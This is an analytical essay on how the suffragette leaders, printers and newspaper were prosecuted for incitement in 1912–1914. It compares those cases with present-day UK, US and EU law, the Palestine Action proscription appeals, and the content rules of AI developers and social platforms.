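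In his summing-up, Coleridge reminded the jury that none of the defendants had denied or disavowed some of the strongest expressions in the prosecution's evidence. He also told them that criminal law deals with intentions, not motives. Under that rule, a speaker who asks women to bring stones intends windows to break, and it could not help her if her motive was to win the vote.

The defendants' motives affected their punishment but not the verdict. The jurors convicted all three but unanimously asked the judge for "the utmost clemency" because of the defendants' "undoubtedly pure motives". Coleridge gave each of them nine months in the second division, the normal prison regime, rather than the first, where prisoners had books, visitors and their own work. He said he would have been more inclined to agree if he had seen any contrition, but they openly meant to go on breaking the law. One juror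 then wrote to the Home Secretary pleading for mercy. On 10 June, within three weeks of the sentence, McKenna announced that the three would move to the first division after all, claiming that this was what the judge wanted. The Labour MP Philip Snowden told the Commons that nobody who had heard the judge could have understood him that way.

The order to pay costs was harder to undo. According to Papers Past's *Nine Months' Gaol*, the court ordered Emmeline Pankhurst and Frederick Pethick-Lawrence to pay for the prosecution, including £351 16s 6d for the Attorney General, Sir Rufus Isaacs, and £340 8s 6d for his colleague Bodkin. Pethick-Lawrence had to sell his country house, and when that did not raise enough he became bankrupt. *Votes for Women* (1913) was still covering the bankruptcy proceedings the following May. Having to pay these costs was probably a stronger deterrent than nine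 months in prison for a publisher with property.

### Persons unknown, and a case without a jury

Emmeline Pankhurst was the only defendant at her next trial, where she was charged with incitement after the explosion at Lloyd George's house. London Museum's *Emmeline Pankhurst Trial, April 1913* (1913) gives the full wording of the charge, which accused her of procuring and inciting "a person or persons unknown" to commit felony, the more serious class of crime. The prosecutors could therefore convict her without knowing who had planted the bomb.

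She pleaded not guilty because the indictment accused her of inciting "wickedly and maliciously", and she said she was neither wicked nor malicious. But she accepted responsibility for every speech she had made. This defence admitted the facts and disputed only how the indictment described them, and it failed for the reason Coleridge had given the year before. On 3 April the court sentenced her to three years' penal servitude, four times her sentence in the window-smashing case. Both cases were about what she had urged others to do, but the crimes she had urged were more serious in the second.

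Twelve days later George Lansbury came before a magistrate. He had given up his seat in Parliament in 1912 to fight it again on votes for women, and had lost. A police inspector persuaded the magistrate that Lansbury was a disturber of the peace and an inciter of crimes. The magistrate bound him over, ordering him to promise good behaviour, with money at stake and prison if he refused. Lansbury challenged the order in the High Court, arguing that the magistrate had no power to make it in a case about seditious language. In *Lansbury v Riley* three judges rejected that argument. One of them, Mr Justice Bray, said it was "much too late" to question such long-settled decisions.

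Gearty explains that binding over appealed to the authorities because it avoided a jury and did not always require proof of a crime. The WSPU's leaders had gone to prison over the "rush" handbill of 1908 after refusing to be bound over. The magistrate relied on an earlier decision about an ultra-Protestant agitator in Liverpool, and he listed the injuries, arrests and stolen watches that followed the handbill. He was judging words by the disorder around them, a test under which a speaker with a rowdy audience would do badly whatever she had intended.

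Binding over also restricted what the speaker might do next but did not suppress the existing text, which makes it more like suspending an account than removing a post.

### Printers, newsagents and hall owners

Police raided the WSPU's headquarters at Lincoln's Inn House on 30 April 1913, while the staff were setting type for the next issue of *The Suffragette*. According to London Museum, they confiscated the type and documents. According to a press report in Papers Past, the women they charged with conspiracy included the WSPU's general organiser, Flora Drummond, its financial secretary and its office manager, as well as the newspaper's assistant editor, sub-editor and business manager. Police arrested Annie Kenney at Dover and also arrested Edwy Clayton, an analytical chemist. They used the Malicious Damage Act of 1861, under which courts had already punished the window-breakers.

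A smaller issue came out anyway on Friday 2 May, headlined "RAIDED!!". The same day, police arrested Sidney Drew, the manager of the company that had printed it.

Accounts differ on what Drew then promised. The National Archives' catalogue entry for *Sidney Granvile Drew's undertaking not to print certain material* (1913), dated 5 May, describes a limited promise. But a cable in Papers Past's *Suffrage Conspiracy Charges* reported that he had apologised, promised to print nothing more for the suffragettes, and been bound over in £1,500. The catalogue title is better evidence because it describes the document itself, though a frightened printer might well have avoided the paper altogether.

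Drew soon returned to publishing the paper, and in May 1914 prosecutors summoned him again, over a January issue that contained incitements to damage property. Taranaki Daily News' *The Suffragettes* (1914) dates that issue 2 January, while another cable in Papers Past gives 22 January. The earlier date is more likely because the paper came out on Fridays, and only 2 January was a Friday. In July a court sentenced Drew to two months in prison, according to Wanganui Herald's *The Suffragettes* (1914).

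Edgar Whitely, the secretary of the Labour Press Company, received a much lighter punishment. Papers Past reported that police arrested him in May 1913 for printing suffragette literature. His case file includes the issue that contains the Front Page passage. The National Archives' *The Suffragette newspaper* describes the charge as inciting people to join the WSPU. Joining was legal, so the charge was presumably about the crimes the paper encouraged, and the file does not prove that anyone objected to the front page in particular. In July a court sentenced Whitely to six days, which Papers Past's *The Suffragettes* called "a nominal sentence". He was freed at once because the sentence ran from the opening of the assizes, the periodic sessions of the higher criminal court.

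In 1909 a court gave Guy Aldred twelve months in prison for printing the *Indian Sociologist*, in which another man's article praised an assassin, according to Evening Post's *Twelve Months' Gaol* (1909). His sentence for printing praise of a murder was six times as long as Drew's for printing incitement to damage property. But three printers are too few to establish a scale, and Aldred's charge was sedition.

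Police also warned the owners and lessors of halls that they could be prosecuted for letting their premises to the WSPU. When an MP asked about this in June 1914, McKenna said that the police had acted "under no Act of Parliament, but under the ordinary exercise of common sense". If an owner refused a booking after such a warning, there was no verdict to appeal against. The owner also had no reason to distinguish between a speech that called for arson and one about divorce law.

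Some Labour politicians thought the government was bluffing. In mid-May 1913 Papers Past reported that Ramsay MacDonald would print *The Suffragette*, although he did not favour militancy, and that Keir Hardie would replace him if the police arrested him. Two days later the National Labour Press broke off its talks with the WSPU. According to Papers Past, the printer was willing to defend the paper's freedom but wanted protection against the cost of legal actions and the exclusion of criminal articles, and the WSPU refused both. A comment of 16 May 1913, reprinted in Church Times' *Liberty of the Suffragette* (2013), mocked the scheme because an issue edited by MacDonald would be *The Suffragette* "in name only".

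### What Bodkin had threatened

At the first hearing after the raid, Bodkin, again appearing for the Crown, gave a warning about future issues of *The Suffragette*. On 5 May 1913, according to Hansard, MPs argued about what he had said. Charles M'Curdy and Josiah Wedgwood understood him to have threatened anyone who printed a paper of that name, whatever it contained. McKenna denied this and said Bodkin had warned anyone who published a paper that incited crime, made speeches inciting crime, or subscribed to a society for promoting crime. McKenna confirmed that the warning extended to wholesale newsagents.

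Under McKenna's version, an official has to read each issue and find something criminal in it, whereas the title is enough under the version Wedgwood attacked. Neither side quoted Bodkin at length, so the best evidence is what the authorities did.

Some of the evidence supports Wedgwood. The police had taken the type for an issue that no member of the public had read. Wedgwood also asked why Drew's printing of the "RAIDED!!" issue was an offence when it contained nothing dangerous. McKenna replied that it certainly contained matter "which ought not to have been printed". Wedgwood said that the court had ruled the question irrelevant. If he was right, Drew's first case depended on the title after all.

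Later events fit McKenna's version better. The Home Office said in mid-May that it had never meant to suppress an issue before seeing what was in it. The charge against Drew in 1914 named incitements in a specific issue. Officials also kept reading the paper closely enough to index it, which they would have had little reason to do if they could prosecute on the title alone.

Wedgwood also made fun of the principle, asking whether the government would suppress all six or seven periodicals for and against women's suffrage, and whether some emotional woman might be driven to violence by reading the *Anti-Suffrage Review*. McKenna answered that arguing for or against the vote was not grounds for prosecution. That part of his rule was clear, but it was hard to decide which articles went beyond arguing for the vote.

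### An index of "Inciting to Crime"

One page of the officials' index survives in the file reproduced by The National Archives. It covers seven weekly issues from 13 June to 25 July 1913 and lists passages "thought to come under heading of 'Inciting to Crime'". Each of its 23 entries gives a page, usually a column, and a few words on the subject. The table sorts the entries by those words alone.

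| Issue | Attacks | Only funds, prisoners or victims | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 June | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 27 June | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 July | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 July | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 18 July | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 25 July | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 10 | 4 |

The four arguments are "The vote the only cure", Annie Kenney's "I am a rebel", "The right to rebel" and an item about how the movement could not be broken. One of the nine entries for attacks also mentions prisoners and their funds. No heading indicates that its text gives instructions, and none is plainly a call to action. The largest group of entries is about people who were already in prison or needed a lawyer.

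That is strange for a list of incitements, and it has at least two possible explanations. The officials may have thought that steady news of burned houses and brave prisoners encouraged readers to copy them. Or they may have been preparing a case against the organisation as a whole. McKenna had said that subscribers to a society for promoting crime could face prosecution, and a column asking for money would help to show who was raising it and for what. If they were preparing such a case, they could have listed the Legal Defence Fund without thinking that the appeal itself was an incitement. The contents of the index fit this second explanation better, although its title supports the first.

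The headings alone do not show an article's tone or full content. A column called "Fires" might be a dry summary or a gleeful one, and "Prison news" might end with an appeal for volunteers. The page numbers run from 573 in the first issue to at least 711 in the last, and the officials marked about one page in six. Without their reasons for leaving the rest unmarked, nobody can calculate an error rate from the index as one would for a modern classifier.

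One entry that can be checked in detail is "Windows smashed", the long report of the Birmingham protests on page 696 of *The Suffragette* of 25 July 1913. It is mainly news, though one of its writers admired Mary Hawkesley's "fighting speech". The index omits the shorter account of the protests, which appeared nearer the front of the issue and supplies the Attack Report passage. It also omits Annie Kenney's article on the page after the Birmingham report, in which she wrote that the government must either give women their rights or kill them for fighting. The entries for each issue run in page order, so the list did not break off before reaching these items. Whoever read the issue may have thought one entry per event was enough, or may have been in a hurry.

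The Birmingham magistrate sorted the same events differently, giving more weight to the value of the broken glass than to speech. He discharged Hawkesley because she had done no damage, although she had urged the crowd to follow her. He fined most of the others 40 shillings, with prison if they refused to pay. He sent the prisoner who called herself Eliza to a higher court for trial because her window was worth £7 19s 6d.

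It is also unclear what the officials did with the index. The page is marked "Ex 14", which suggests an exhibit, but the issues it covers are too late for the conspiracy trial of June 1913 and for Whitely's case, and too early for Drew's second case. The index is evidence of what officials suspected, but no conviction described here can have rested on it.

### The papers that gave practical help

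The raid had produced much more serious material. The Spectator (1913) reported that the seized documents included a paper headed "Various Suggestions", which proposed destroying several kinds of property. Bodkin also described a letter in which a man in Hamburg told Kerr, the office manager, how to disrupt an audience.

The most striking item was a scheme somebody had sent to Drummond for setting fire to dockyards. According to the cabled reports, its author put the cost at £20 and the damage at £20,000. One cable in Papers Past reads as if the fires had already happened, probably because it lost a word or two on its way to New Zealand. But Papers Past's *Scheme to Burn Dockyards* and the Gisborne Times report of the hearing both describe a plan, and The Spectator, which did not depend on a cable from London, also called it a scheme. None of these reports shows that Drummond asked for the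 plan or agreed to it, or connects it with the fire at Portsmouth dockyard seven months later.

These documents differ from *The Suffragette* in ways unrelated to politics. Page 696 of the newspaper reported what women had done in Birmingham on Monday, while the dockyard letter described how someone proposed to carry out an attack. The letter was operational content, and sending it to an organiser who might use it was facilitation, even if she threw it away. It was also private, and the prosecutors found it by searching an office.

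The sentences in June 1913 followed roughly the same division. Papers Past's *Suffragette Trial* reports that the jury convicted Clayton and six women of conspiracy and incitement. Clayton, whom the report identified as the source of the "suggestions", got 21 months, the longest term. Kenney got 18, and the two women who ran the office and its finances got at least a year each. The three from the newspaper got six to nine months, and the jury strongly recommended mercy for them. Drummond was not among the seven, and in July a court postponed her case for three months because of her health.

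The sentences do not clearly show that the court punished practical help more than words. Bodkin had told the magistrate that Clayton worked for payment, which may have counted against him, and the newspaper's staff were junior to Kenney. Emmeline Pankhurst, a leader whose words had preceded a bombing, received three years for incitement, well over a year more than Clayton, a chemist with a list of ideas. Below the leadership, though, the people who wrote and sold the paper were treated most leniently.

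The judge, Mr Justice Phillimore, took the same view of motive as Coleridge. He thought some militants acted from pride, mischief or a wish for money, but he assumed these defendants sincerely believed they were serving a good cause. He then quoted a writer who had called it "treason to the Almighty" to believe that the end justifies the means. He sent the defendants to the third division, the harshest, partly because it allowed fewer communications with outsiders, which he thought would give them less chance to give or receive bad advice.

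### Whether suppression stopped the paper

The issue numbers suggest that *The Suffragette* did not miss a week after the raid, Drew's arrest or the June convictions. The issue of 14 March 1913 was No. 22, and University of Waterloo's *The Suffragette newspaper no 29 v 1 from May 2 1913* (1913) records the "RAIDED!!" issue, seven weeks later, as No. 29. The issue of 25 July was No. 41, and *The Suffragette* (1914) of 3 July was No. 90, both of which fit an unbroken weekly count. An editor could in principle have numbered an issue that hardly anyone saw.

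The pressure led to at least one shortened issue, made printers harder to find and probably helped to reduce circulation. It did not remove the paper's editor, Christabel Pankhurst, who was out of reach in France and whose name was still on the front page in July 1914. In May 1913 the WSPU had refused to leave out criminal articles, although doing so might have secured a sympathetic printer.

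## What present-day law says about encouraging damage to property

Parliament abolished the common-law offence of incitement in England and Wales in 2008, so a prosecutor bringing a case over Emmeline Pankhurst's speeches today would use newer offences. The Serious Crime Act 2007 covers encouraging any crime, even breaking a single window. The terrorism Acts apply to fewer crimes but cover more kinds of speech, including some praise. Companies take much of the vocabulary in their content rules from the terrorism Acts.

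### Encouraging an ordinary crime

Under section 44 of the Serious Crime Act, a person commits an offence by doing something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime, intending to encourage or assist it. Section 45 covers someone who has no such intention but believes that the crime will happen and that their act will encourage or assist it. Neither offence requires anyone to go on to commit the crime. A jury cannot find intention under section 44 merely because encouragement was a foreseeable result.

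A speech urging people to break windows would today be encouraging criminal damage. This offence requires no minimum amount of damage, unlike the £5 minimum that defendants argued about in 1912. The maximum sentence is ten years, or life if the offender used fire, and a person who encourages the crime faces the same maximum as the person who commits it.

Pankhurst's call at the Albert Hall for those who could break windows to do so would easily fall under section 44. A leaflet telling them where to collect a hammer would too, because "assisting" includes making a crime easier to commit. Praise for a past attack is harder to prosecute, because the speaker must have meant to encourage another crime or believed that one would follow.

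The Act also provides a defence of acting reasonably, and courts weigh the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's purpose when considering it. Motive can therefore count for slightly more than Coleridge allowed in 1912. But a campaigner who wants windows broken is unlikely to persuade a court that it was reasonable to encourage people to break them.

### When damage counts as terrorism

Section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2000 defines terrorism as the use or threat of action that meets three conditions:

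1. The action involves serious violence against a person or serious damage to property, endangers someone else's life, creates a serious risk to public health or safety, or aims to disrupt an electronic system seriously.
2. Its design is to influence a government or an international governmental organisation, or to intimidate the public or a section of it.
3. Its purpose is to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

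If the action involves firearms or explosives, the second condition does not have to be met. The definition has no exception for attacks on empty buildings, for good causes or for people who cannot vote.

The bombing of Lloyd George's house in February 1913 would meet this definition if the damage was serious, because the cause was political and a prosecutor need not prove whom the bombers hoped to influence when explosives are used. Fire is not an explosive, so a prosecutor would have to prove that intention for the burning of a country house. This would be easy because the WSPU's leaders said repeatedly that they damaged property to influence the government.

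Window-smashing is a closer case. The Act does not define "serious", and one broken pane is surely not enough. A prosecutor could argue that the total damage from the March 1912 attack on the West End was serious. The defence would answer that each woman broke only a few windows.

### Praise for conduct that others should copy

Section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2006 makes it an offence to publish a statement that encourages terrorism. The prosecution has to prove that:

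- the defendant published the statement to members of the public, or caused someone else to
- a reasonable person would be likely to understand it as encouraging some of them, directly or indirectly, to commit, prepare or instigate terrorism
- the defendant intended to encourage them or was reckless about whether the statement would do so

Indirect encouragement includes glorification, which the Act defines as any form of praise or celebration. But praise counts only if members of the public could reasonably be expected to infer that the conduct "should be emulated by them in existing circumstances". Praise for one past attack can meet this test if the audience could reasonably be expected to infer that they should copy that type of conduct.

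A court must consider the statement as a whole and the circumstances and manner of its publication. It does not matter whether anyone was encouraged. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

In her Broken Pane speech at a private dinner in February 1912, Emmeline Pankhurst toasted the stone-throwers and recruited for the next demonstration. This was direct encouragement. Listeners would also have inferred from her praise that they should do the same, in circumstances that had not changed since the guests threw the stones. Her intention was plain. If the 2006 Act had been in force, she might have argued that speaking at a private dinner was not publication to the public, but *Votes for Women* then printed the speech, and anyone could buy the paper for a penny. Her best defence would have been that broken windows were not serious enough damage to be terrorism. Even if that defence had succeeded,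 section 44 of the Serious Crime Act would still have applied.

Suppose a publisher reprints the speech in a school history book. Women now have the vote, there is no demonstration to join, and the book adds a date, an introduction and some questions, so a reasonable reader would take the speech as a historical source. The publisher does not intend pupils to break windows and has little reason to expect that they will. If the prosecution could allege only recklessness, the publisher would also have a defence, provided that the speech neither expressed the publisher's views nor had its endorsement, and that the book's presentation made this clear.

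That defence might fail if the book called Pankhurst a heroine and endorsed her methods. The emulation test would still protect the publisher, because a pupil can admire what women did in 1912 without inferring that anyone should do it now. The answer could change if a present-day group reprinted the speech on a leaflet with the address of a company it wanted to shut down, since "existing circumstances" need not involve the original cause.

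Different provisions cover instructions. Section 2 of the 2006 Act covers distributing publications that are useful for committing terrorism, as well as those that encourage it. Section 58 of the 2000 Act makes it an offence to collect or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse, such as journalism or academic research. Section 58 is the closest UK law comes to a rule about operational content, because it applies even to text with no political message.

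### What online services must remove

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services where users share content to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering the kinds that Parliament listed as priorities, and take illegal content down swiftly once they know about it. Search engines have somewhat different duties. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company that breaches its duties up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

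The Online Safety Act 2023's list of priority offences includes encouraging terrorism and inviting support for a proscribed organisation, but not criminal damage. Other offences generally make content illegal under the Act only if the victim or intended victim is an individual. A post urging people to smash a tobacconist's window might be illegal content, while the same post about a ministry's window would not be, unless the damage was serious enough to be terrorism. This distinction is an odd fit for the WSPU's campaign, which attacked both shops and government buildings.

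Online companies have to judge whether content is illegal without a trial. Under section 192 of the Online Safety Act 2023, a provider must treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of the offence is present, including the state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence may succeed. This standard is much lower than the one for a criminal conviction, which requires a jury to be sure. In its December 2024 guidance, Ofcom told providers to use the information reasonably available to them, which can include the surrounding posts and any complaint. If someone posts a photograph of an old speech without comment, the provider may have almost no evidence of their intention.

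Ofcom accepts that a provider need not judge whether each post is illegal if it enforces its own terms and those terms prohibit at least as much as the law does. This gives companies a practical reason to write rules broader than the criminal offences.

### The American and European tests

American law protects much more advocacy of crime. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked at a filmed rally of possible "revengeance". It held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if it is directed to inciting or producing "imminent lawless action" and is likely to do so. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the court applied this test to a demonstrator who had said the crowd would take the street later, and held that illegal action at some indefinite future time was not imminent.

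Under that test, Broken Pane would probably be protected, because Pankhurst was recruiting for a future demonstration. The test would not protect a speaker who told a crowd already holding stones to throw them now. The law also treats practical help differently from advocacy. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court rejected a publisher's *Brandenburg* defense and let victims' relatives sue it over a manual for contract killers.

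The European Union's regulation on terrorist content online, which has applied since June 2022, governs the removal of content and does not create a crime. An authority in a member state can order a hosting company to remove or block terrorist content within one hour. The definition covers material that advocates terrorist offences, including by glorifying them, if it creates a danger that someone may commit one. It also covers recruitment, threats, and instruction in weapons or other specific methods for terrorist purposes.

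EU law is narrower than UK law on property. Destroying private property can be a terrorist offence only if the destruction is extensive and likely to endanger life or cause major economic loss. The offender must also have a terrorist aim, such as unduly compelling a government to act. Most of the WSPU's window-breaking would not meet this definition, but the bomb by the reservoir near Penistone might well do so.

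The regulation explicitly exempts material disseminated for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes, or to counter terrorism. The exemption includes polemical or controversial views expressed in public debate. The authorities must assess the material's true purpose, so labelling a bomb manual "for research" is not enough to exempt it.

| Test | Speech covered | Need harm be likely? | Reprint in a school book |
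|---|---|---|---|
| Serious Crime Act 2007 | Anything capable of encouraging or assisting a crime, with intention or belief | No | Lawful without that intention or belief |
| Terrorism Act 2006, section 1 | Direct or indirect encouragement of terrorism, with intention or recklessness | No | Lawful unless it encourages terrorism now |
| *Brandenburg* | Advocacy directed to imminent lawless action | Yes | Protected |
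| EU regulation | Incitement, recruitment, instruction and threats | For incitement, it must cause a danger | Express exception |

### The ban on Palestine Action

Unlike these tests, proscription applies to a named organisation. Palestine Action has become the main test case for proscribing a group whose chief aim was to damage property. Huda Ammori co-founded it in 2020 to stop what the group called Israel's arms trade in Britain, and its main target was the defence company Elbit Systems UK.

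According to the High Court's *R(Ammori) v SSHD* (2026), police counted 385 direct actions by Palestine Action. The government's terrorism analysts classed three of them as terrorism because they caused serious damage to property: attacks on Thales in Glasgow in 2022, and on Instro Precision in Kent and Elbit in Bristol in 2024. The analysts also concluded that the group promoted terrorism by publicising the Bristol attack and celebrating the people accused of it as "political prisoners". *The Suffragette* celebrated jailed suffragettes in much the same way in 1913.

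The analysts also relied on the group's "Underground Manual", which gave advice on forming secret cells, avoiding arrest and damaging property, and linked to a list of suggested targets. This operational content is much closer to the papers that police seized at Lincoln's Inn House than to the articles in *The Suffragette*.

On 20 June 2025 activists broke into the Royal Air Force base at Brize Norton and sprayed paint on two military aircraft. Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, confirmed her decision to proscribe their group the same day, after months of official advice. Both Houses of Parliament approved the order, which took effect on 5 July.

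Since then it has been a crime to belong to Palestine Action or to invite support for it. It is also a crime to express an opinion supportive of the group while reckless about whether this will encourage a listener to support it, or to display an article in public that arouses reasonable suspicion of support. The earlier case *R v Choudary* established that "support" includes approval and endorsement. The words need not mention violence. In this respect proscription resembles the version of Bodkin's warning that Wedgwood attacked in 1913, under which the title of a newspaper was enough. The WSPU is not proscribed, so praising it is not an offence under these rules.

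Campaigners responded by holding signs that read "I oppose genocide. I support Palestine Action." The Straits Times' *UK ban on Palestine Action is challenged at top court* (2026) reports more than 3,600 arrests linked to support for the group by June 2026 and more than 4,000 by early November. The June figure was more than a third of all terrorism arrests in Britain since September 2001. By mid-June prosecutors had charged more than 700 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.K.’s ban on Palestine Action under terror legislation was lawful* (2026), but none had been convicted because the cases were on hold until the appeal.

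National police guidance, quoted by the High Court, distinguished support for the group from support for its cause, so neither the words "shut down Elbit Systems" nor opposition to the ban counted as support for the group. The court also expected that teachers could, in most cases, safely mention the group in a class on direct action, because the context would show that they were not expressing support for it. The judges accepted that some teachers and journalists would censor themselves anyway.

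### Why the High Court and the Court of Appeal disagreed

On 13 February 2026 the High Court ruled that the ban on Palestine Action was unlawful, but it rejected the group's description of itself as non-violent. The judges could not accept that damage to property, whatever its extent, involved no violence. They also pointed to the risk that people carrying heavy tools and trying to avoid detection would injure somebody.

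The court nevertheless found two faults in the decision. The Home Secretary had a published policy on when to ban a group that met the legal definition, and the judges read it as a limit on her power. Officials had recommended the ban largely because it would give the police extra powers. The court reasoned that those powers would be just as useful against any group that met the definition, so they were not a reason to ban this one in particular.

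The court also found that the ban interfered too much with freedom of expression and assembly. Although the European Convention on Human Rights doesn't protect violent protest, the Home Secretary still had to justify the restrictions on people who wanted to protest peacefully under Palestine Action's name. The court thought ordinary criminal law could deal with the attackers, some of whom faced charges carrying a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The group's terrorist acts had "not yet reached the level, scale and persistence" that would justify a ban.

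The ban stayed in force while the government appealed. On 15 June five Court of Appeal judges unanimously reversed the ruling. According to the court's official summary, *Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), they held that the policy did not limit the factors the Home Secretary could consider. They also thought the High Court had given too little weight to her judgement on national security and to the group's "escalating trajectory".

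The Court of Appeal's reading of the policy is better because the policy introduced its list of factors with the word "including". But the High Court's point about logic still holds, since the convenience of a ban is a weak reason for choosing one group over another.

The disagreement about ordinary criminal law matters more. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v R (Ammori)* (2026) quotes the appeal judges' view that prosecutions punish individuals after the event and "will not directly disrupt the organisation itself". A secretive group may also hide its plans so well that the police have nothing to investigate. However, the judges acknowledged that most banned organisations advocate violence against people, and that banning one whose primary objective was damage to property was unusual. They accepted that a significant number of law-abiding people might now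 be afraid to express pro-Palestinian views, but thought the core of free expression was untouched because people could still support the group's objectives, including the closure of Elbit.

That distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply to someone who admires a group mainly for its methods. An essay arguing that it is right to damage arms factories supports no named organisation, though it might encourage terrorism under the 2006 Act if the damage it advocates is serious. If the writer adds that Palestine Action understood this best, publishing the essay may also be a crime under the 2000 Act.

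The courts have not settled whether the three attacks were terrorism. Kosmin (2026), a barrister who acted for the Home Secretary, notes that Ammori did not dispute in either court that her group was "concerned in terrorism". The courts therefore had to decide whether it was justified to ban a group that already met that definition.

### The comparison with the suffragettes

The Court of Appeal added that Palestine Action was not a civil disobedience group "like the suffragettes operating transparently in the open". This description of the suffragettes is at best half true. Emmeline Pankhurst spoke openly and accepted responsibility for a bombing, but her followers set fires at night and many were never caught. The judges also mentioned that Palestine Action had caused injuries, but suffragette attacks injured people too, including postmen in Dundee.

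Hearst (2026), in *'A fantasy'*, reported criticism that the ruling whitewashed the history of civil disobedience. The judges may have had in mind a tradition that Lord Hoffmann described in *R v Jones*, a 2006 case about anti-war protesters. He said that people who break the law on grounds of conscience are "sometimes vindicated by history" (quoted by Ni Chearnaigh, 2026, in a post for Garden Court Chambers), and he gave the suffragettes as his example. But he added the conditions that protesters should show a sense of proportion and accept the legal penalties. The High Court applied a similar definition, under which civil disobedience is public, non-violent and restrained. The WSPU's arson campaign falls outside that definition, unlike the Women's Freedom League's long wait outside Parliament with its petition.

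Ammori's lawyer, Raza Husain, argued in the Supreme Court that the suffragettes and other groups had used tactics "similar or more extreme than Palestine Action". He is right about the tactics, but the comparison helps his client only if judges think that banning the WSPU would have been wrong. A judge who applied the Court of Appeal's reasoning to 1913 would find secret attacks, a newspaper that celebrated them, and an escalation from stones to bombs within about a year. The historical mistake therefore barely weakens the ruling, which depended mainly on the assessment of future risk.

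### The appeal to the Supreme Court

The Jewish Chronicle's *Palestine Action founder allowed to appeal proscription in Supreme Court* (2026) reported on 30 July that Ammori could appeal to the Supreme Court. The hearing began on 4 November. The newspaper's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) reported her side's argument that the ban was disproportionate and undermined counter-terrorism law, and that only about one per cent of the group's activities could be called terrorism. The arithmetic is right, since three of 385 is 0.8%. It is less clear whether the proportion matters, because a group could lower it by adding hundreds of harmless protests without making three serious attacks any less dangerous.

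The government replied that the three attacks were not outliers and that the group's targets went well beyond Elbit. This account comes from Savage Minds' *Palestine Action Appeal*, whose author watched the hearing and is openly hostile to the ban, but it matches what the lower courts recorded. The High Court had declined to treat the attacks as outliers partly because Ammori gave so little evidence about how the group planned its actions.

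Two Jewish organisations, the Jewish Leadership Council and the Community Security Trust, also intervened in support of the ban. According to Jewish News' *JLC and CST permitted to intervene in Palestine Action Supreme Court appeal*, they said that activists had attacked Jewish charities and Jewish-owned businesses, and that the ban had made a wide range of Jewish institutions safer. Their submission covers harm that a count of terrorist incidents leaves out, because a smashed shopfront may frighten the people inside even if it is too minor to be terrorism.

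The Supreme Court had not ruled on the ban on Palestine Action by 3 December 2026, when an Old Bailey jury convicted eight activists over the raid on Instro Precision. The Times of Israel's *8 Palestine Action activists convicted over attack on UK defense company* (2026) reports that all eight were found guilty of criminal damage and burglary, and six also of violent disorder. Ammori's side can argue that the verdicts prove ordinary criminal law works, and the government can reply that they came nearly two and a half years after the raid. If the court overturns the ban, prosecutors may drop the charges against people who held signs, but the convictions for the raid do not depend on the ban.

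## What AI developers and social platforms forbid

A company can refuse to carry a text that no court would punish. Its staff do not have to prove a crime, and the usual penalty is a closed account, so its rules can be short and broad. How those rules treat the WSPU's words depends largely on a few verbs, such as "facilitate", "promote" and "glorify".

### Rules for users and rules for models

AI developers publish usage policies for customers and separate rules for what the model itself should write. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers what people may do with Claude, its AI model, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) cover ChatGPT and the company's other products. The most detailed rules for models are in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which the company describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its "formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic's counterpart, Claude's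 constitution, relies more on the model's judgement than on lists of forbidden content.

A conversation can break a developer's rules for model behavior without breaking its usage policy for users, or the reverse. Suppose a user asks for an annotated copy of the Broken Pane speech and then prints it on a leaflet urging people to smash a bank's windows. The user has broken the usage policy, although the model's response was acceptable. If the model writes a new recruiting pamphlet for a researcher who never shares it, the fault lies mainly in the model's behavior.

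The *Model Spec* also describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that they "do not yet fully reflect" it, so a model's answer is weak evidence of what the rule requires. The wording discussed here comes from the edition of 27 October 2025. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention unspecified small edits but no change to the rule on extremism.

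Social platforms judge posts that people have already written, which is closer to what officials did with *The Suffragette* in 1913. The table gives the rules of Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram) and YouTube as of 2025, though both companies revise them often.

| Who | Clause | Does property count? | Does praise alone count? | Exceptions stated | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Inciting, facilitating or promoting violent extremism or terrorism | Unclear | Depends on "promote" | None | Copy of 26 November 2026 |
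| Anthropic | Facilitating or promoting violence or intimidation | Yes, by name | Depends on "promote" | None | Same |
| Anthropic | Facilitating attacks on critical infrastructure | Infrastructure only | No | None | Same |
| Anthropic | Encouraging, glorifying or facilitating disruption of electoral or civic processes | If damage disrupts the process | Yes | None | Same |
| OpenAI | *Model Spec*: extremist agendas that promote violence | Unclear | Yes | Critical, discouraging or factual discussion | 27 October 2025 |
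| OpenAI | *Model Spec*: detailed steps for harmful or illicit acts | Yes, by name | No | Transforming the user's own text | Same |
| OpenAI | *Model Spec*: facilitating or encouraging illicit behaviour | If the damage is illegal | Only if it encourages or promotes the act | None, though neutral facts are allowed | Same |
| OpenAI | *Usage policies*: terrorism or violence | Unclear | Not mentioned | None for history or education | 20 November 2026 |
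| OpenAI | *Usage policies*: destruction of another's property | Yes, by name | Not mentioned | None for history or education | Same |
| Google | Facilitating violent extremism, illegal activity or incitement to violence | As an illegal activity | Not mentioned | Education, documentary, science, art, public benefit | 17 December 2024 |
| Meta | Violence and incitement | Some threats to places | Not in general | Condemning, raising awareness | 2025 |
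| Meta | Coordinating harm and promoting crime | Yes, including vandalism | Mainly for one's own or associates' acts | Debate about whether an act should be legal | 2025 |
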